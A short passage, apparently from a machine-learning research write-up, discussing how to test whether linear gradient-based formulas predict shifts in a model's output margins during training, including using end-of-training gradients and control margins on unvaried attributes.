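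Repeating the prediction with gradients from the end of training would help locate any failure. If only the later gradients predict the shifts correctly, the linear formulas work but the initial features are out of date. If neither set does, the shifts are too large for a linear approximation. The list should also include margins that depend on attributes no training pair varied. A frozen model with separate weights predicts no movement in those margins, so any consistent shift must come from changes in the features.
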